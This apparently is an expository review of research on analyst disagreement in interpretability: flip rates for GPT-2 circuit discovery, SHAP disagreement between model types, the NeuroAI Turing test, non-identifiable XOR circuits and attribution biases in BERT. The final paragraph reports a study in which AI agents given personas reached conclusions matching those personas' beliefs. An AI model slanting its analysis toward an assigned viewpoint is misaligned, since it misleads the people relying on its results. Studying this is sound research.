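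Competent analysts do disagree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that 29 teams with the same football data reached different conclusions about the size and statistical significance of an effect, and that 73 teams testing a hypothesis about social policy disagreed even about the direction of the effect. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in interpretability. Two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too different to compare directly.

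### Thousands of analyses of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues point out that a circuit depends on the estimation procedure as well as the network. Mahale measured how much the procedure matters by analysing one behaviour of GPT-2 small in thousands of ways. The behaviour was completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John at the store. Mahale published the plan before running the main analysis and took every analysis option from an existing implementation.

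| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method of scoring connections | 7 |
| Ablation method, with the type of altered prompt where it uses one | 22 |
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt wording | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Multiplying the options gives 18,480 analyses. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominated it (early, middle or late) and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible claims.

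The *flip rate* is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims, then 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, and F is 1 − 28/90 = 0.69.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, with a confidence interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. For k claims, the flip rate is highest when analyses are spread evenly over the claims, at about 1 − 1/k. That maximum is 88.9% for nine claims, so the observed rate is 82% of it. The most common claim, a distributed circuit dominated by early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, a sparse circuit dominated by late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes allowing a claim in an official filing only if a large majority of defensible analyses lead to it, which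 means at least 80% in the most lenient version of the rule.

Two analysts would file different statements 73.2% of the time, but much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among pairs of circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate reflects only disagreement about location. It was 27.5% for these pairs, and still 27.1% when the claim mentioned only the layers.

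To find out how much agreement chance would produce, Mahale generated random circuits with the same sizes as the real ones.

| Pairs compared | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Both with 50 connections | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| Both with 1,000 connections | 51.3% | 0% |

With size held constant, the discovered circuits are more consistent overall than random ones, and their agreement is about 35% of the way from random to perfect. They look less consistent in the top row because a random circuit with 1,000 connections touches every component of the network, so all such circuits lead to the same claim. The bottom row also shows that meaningless circuits can agree perfectly.

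Fixing the seed lowered the overall flip rate by only 0.09 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for fixing the performance measure. The seed figure comes from analyses that shared a seed but differed in other ways, so it does not directly show how often a new seed alone would change a claim. The results for circuit size are more informative, because the ablation method, altered prompts, threshold and performance measure together accounted for about 88% of the variance in its logarithm. Even if the seed caused all the remaining variance, repeating an analysis with new seeds would give a reliability of about 0.88. A researcher who estimated a noise ceiling this way would have found it reassuringly high and missed most of the disagreement between analysts.

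The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but has not yet done so. The surviving analyses are also unbalanced, because 52% used comprehensiveness as the performance measure, compared with the planned 25%. Other ways of dividing circuits into size classes gave flip rates from 70% to 77%, so the choice of size classes did not create the result.

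### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Agreement can also mean that several good models make a prediction for the same reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested this on 24 tabular datasets, such as medical and financial records. It trained four decision-tree models and one logistic regression, and selected the cases on which all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. It then ranked the input features for each model using SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the features, and correlated the rankings between models.

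Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. Two tree models correlated at 0.68 on average, but a tree model and the logistic regression correlated at only 0.42. For criminal defendants whom XGBoost (a tree model) and the logistic regression both rated as likely to reoffend, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions, while the logistic regression gave the most to age.

Part of the reason is that the two types of model can represent different things. In a linear model, the attribution for feature j is

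w_j × (x_j − average of x_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight. This value depends on no other feature. If education matters more for people with more experience, a tree model can give education a different amount of credit for different people with the same schooling, but a linear model cannot.

SHAP values depend in principle only on a model's outputs and the data, so two models with identical outputs for every possible input should have identical attributions. These models gave the same yes-or-no answers for the selected cases, but they were not fully equivalent, because they could differ in their probabilities and on other inputs. Each explanation may therefore be right about its own model. Disagreement between the explanations is a problem for someone who wants to know what makes people reoffend, but it is not evidence that either model's attribution is wrong.

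Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model rather than random variation in training, because copies of XGBoost trained with different seeds correlated at 1.000. That test may have been too easy, since XGBoost is deterministic at its default settings. Neural networks trained with different seeds correlated at only 0.55, slightly above the 0.51 between neural networks and tree models.

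The proposed remedy is a reliability score for each case x, which averages the rank correlation ρ over all pairs of k models:

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(attributions of model i, attributions of model j)

Thackshanaramana considers an explanation stable if R is above 0.7 and unreliable if it is below 0.5. When R was computed from four models, the fifth agreed with them in 89.2% of the high-scoring cases and 34.1% of the low-scoring ones. The thresholds came from the same datasets, so they may work less well on others.

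The score also depends on which models are included. Six of the ten pairs in this study consist of two tree models. If the tree models correlated with one another at 0.95 and with the logistic regression at 0.40, R would be (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.40)/10 = 0.73. The explanation would count as stable even though the only model of a different type disagreed with all the others.

### Consistency between brains

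Neuroscientists can also use agreement as the standard when they test neural networks as models of the brain. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another, and uses this standard instead of the noise ceiling. Alan Turing's original test was whether people could distinguish a machine's behaviour from a human's, and the NeuroAI version applies the same idea to internal activity as well as behaviour.

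Let X_i be the recordings from animal i, X_m the activations of the model, and M a measure of the distance between them. The researcher calculates two sets of distances:

between brains: M(X_i, X_j) for every pair of animals

between model and brains: M(X_m, X_i) for every animal

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. For measures based on correlation, Feather and colleagues first correct both sets for noise, so the remaining differences between brains are real individual differences.

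Consistency between individuals can be much lower than the noise ceiling. On several common tests of visual areas, models already reach about 90% of this consistency. Feather and colleagues conclude that these tests leave models little room to improve and that the field needs new ones. But in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best models are still far below the consistency between animals.

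A model that captures what many brains have in common could predict each of them better than any other single brain does, so consistency between brains is not an upper limit on a model's score. Similarly, Richie and colleagues' model agreed with annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. A model that matches the consistency between brains is as typical as another individual, but it may still miss much of what is reproducible in each brain.

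The test can also be too easy to pass with few animals. Three animals give three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. With so few distances, a one-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if the model's distances are all larger. Feather and colleagues' definition counts a p-value equal to the significance level as a pass, so at the usual level of 0.05 no model could fail the rank test, and only the comparison of average distances could reject a bad model.

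### When several explanations fit

Low agreement may also reflect non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations meet the same criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for incompatible explanations, which address the same behaviour in the same way but involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

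Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in an average of about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

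If two analysts each chose one of the 85 perfect circuits at random, they would choose different ones 98.8% of the time, even though neither had made a measurement error. The limit of √((1 + r)/2) does not apply here because it assumes that both analysts are estimating the same right answer.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to larger ones. However, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

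Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that does so reliably. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs needs stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

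### Comparing what circuits do

Circuits that are valid alternatives should work equally well, but circuits that differ because of errors or because they capture different mechanisms should not. A researcher can therefore compare what circuits do as well as which connections they contain. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a task in which Pythia models must copy a word from earlier in the text. They divided words into four bands from rare to common, added a mixed set, and searched for a circuit three times per set in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

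To check that the comparison could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow two rules. A symbol at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules.

Overlap in the table below is the number of connections that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. For circuits from the same condition, transfer compares a circuit's accuracy on another circuit's data with its accuracy on its own data. For circuits from different conditions, transfer is how much the connections specific to one condition help on the other conditions, relative to how much they help on that condition.

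| Circuits compared | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, same word band, new sample | 0.39–0.80 | 99–102% |
| Copying, different word bands | 0.37–0.76 | 81–97% |
| Control networks, same rule | 0.79 | 99.9% |
| Control networks, different rules | 0.21 | −6% |

Circuits for rare and common words overlap little, but each works well on the other's words. In the control networks, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Low overlap therefore suggests several versions of one mechanism when transfer is high, and different mechanisms or failed searches when transfer is low.

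Keeping the most widely shared connections also worked, if the standard for sharing was not too strict. Requiring a connection to appear in all five word sets discarded too much, because different searches kept different but interchangeable routes. In the largest model, the connections that met this standard retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, relaxing the standard to at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between those connections and the full circuits.

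The comparison must keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which raised the accuracy of the connections found in all five sets by 22 to 85 percentage points. This makes incomplete circuits appear to work and can hide real differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for differences at particular word positions or inside components.

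Mahale concluded that the circuits in the GPT-2 study, by contrast, were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size, so many of them barely performed the task and were not valid alternatives.

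Kappa is also uninformative for accurate circuits, because it depends on whether their few errors fall on the same examples. The copying circuits in the four larger Pythia models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%. Circuits with those accuracies would agree on 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, and Bayat Makou and colleagues observed agreement of 78–93%. By Mahale's measure, these circuits might look unrelated too, despite their high transfer. A better test for GPT-2 would keep only the circuits that perform the task well and check whether they respond similarly to the same interventions.

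Even a perfect functional match may not show how a network computes its answer. All 85 circuits in the XOR network produce the right outputs, so comparing their outputs cannot show which logical steps the network uses.

### Agreement from a shared bias

A reliable measurement may still lack *validity*, which means measuring the right thing. Suppose that each analyst's scores are the sum of the true importances, a bias that all analysts share, and noise specific to each analyst. If the three parts are unrelated, then

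agreement = (variance of truth + variance of shared bias) / total variance

correlation with the truth = √(variance of truth / total variance)

With invented variances that add up to 10, three very different situations produce the same agreement.

| Truth | Shared bias | Individual noise | Agreement | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
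| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Agreement cannot distinguish these situations. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore treat their stability check for explanation scores as a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity. The check requires repeated scores to have an intraclass correlation (a measure of their agreement) of at least 0.50.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for shared biases where there was nothing to explain. They created sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, labeled them at random, and trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on them with ten seeds each. As expected, the networks did no better than guessing. They then used six attribution methods to identify the most important token in each test sequence. Without bias, the chosen tokens should have been spread evenly over the 20 positions.

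Kamp and colleagues used three measures, all based on a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

| Distance between | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Results from different seeds | How much the preference varies between training runs |
| Results combined over all seeds and an even spread | The overall preference of the method and network together |
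| One method and the other methods | How unusual the method is |

The results from individual seeds differed by more than random sampling would explain, so each trained network had its own pattern. Combining the seeds should partly cancel preferences that vary between them, but strong preferences remained. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the simplest gradient method's results were 0.66 from an even spread and strongly favoured the start of the text. For BERT, the same method's distances on the three artificial datasets were 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44. Because the labels were random, seeing the same positions highlighted in one network after another would not be a discovery about the data, though someone might mistake it for one.

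Some of this preference may come from the networks, which could have accidentally learned to respond more to certain positions. An attribution that reflected this would be faithful. But other methods gave different results for the same networks, so the methods also introduce preferences. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, so they did not reveal the problem.

The study also found some evidence for consensus. In all six combinations of network and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others in its choice of positions was also the furthest from an even spread. For preferences between particular words or punctuation marks, this was true in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual method may be more likely to be wrong.

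That pattern depends on most methods being only mildly biased. When most results lie near an even spread, a strongly biased method stands out from both the spread and the other methods. If five of the six methods had favoured the first word, the one unbiased method would have looked like the outlier. Agreement is better evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. An intervention can test whether the words they agree on affect the output.

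Analysts, including AI systems, can also share biases. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On a dataset about immigration that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with different ideologies. Agents with the same persona could therefore agree because they share a bias. Miao and colleagues propose sampling many plausible analyses with AI agents and reporting how often one would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. This can expose an unusual choice of analysis, but if all the sampled agents share a bias, a wrong result would look ordinary.
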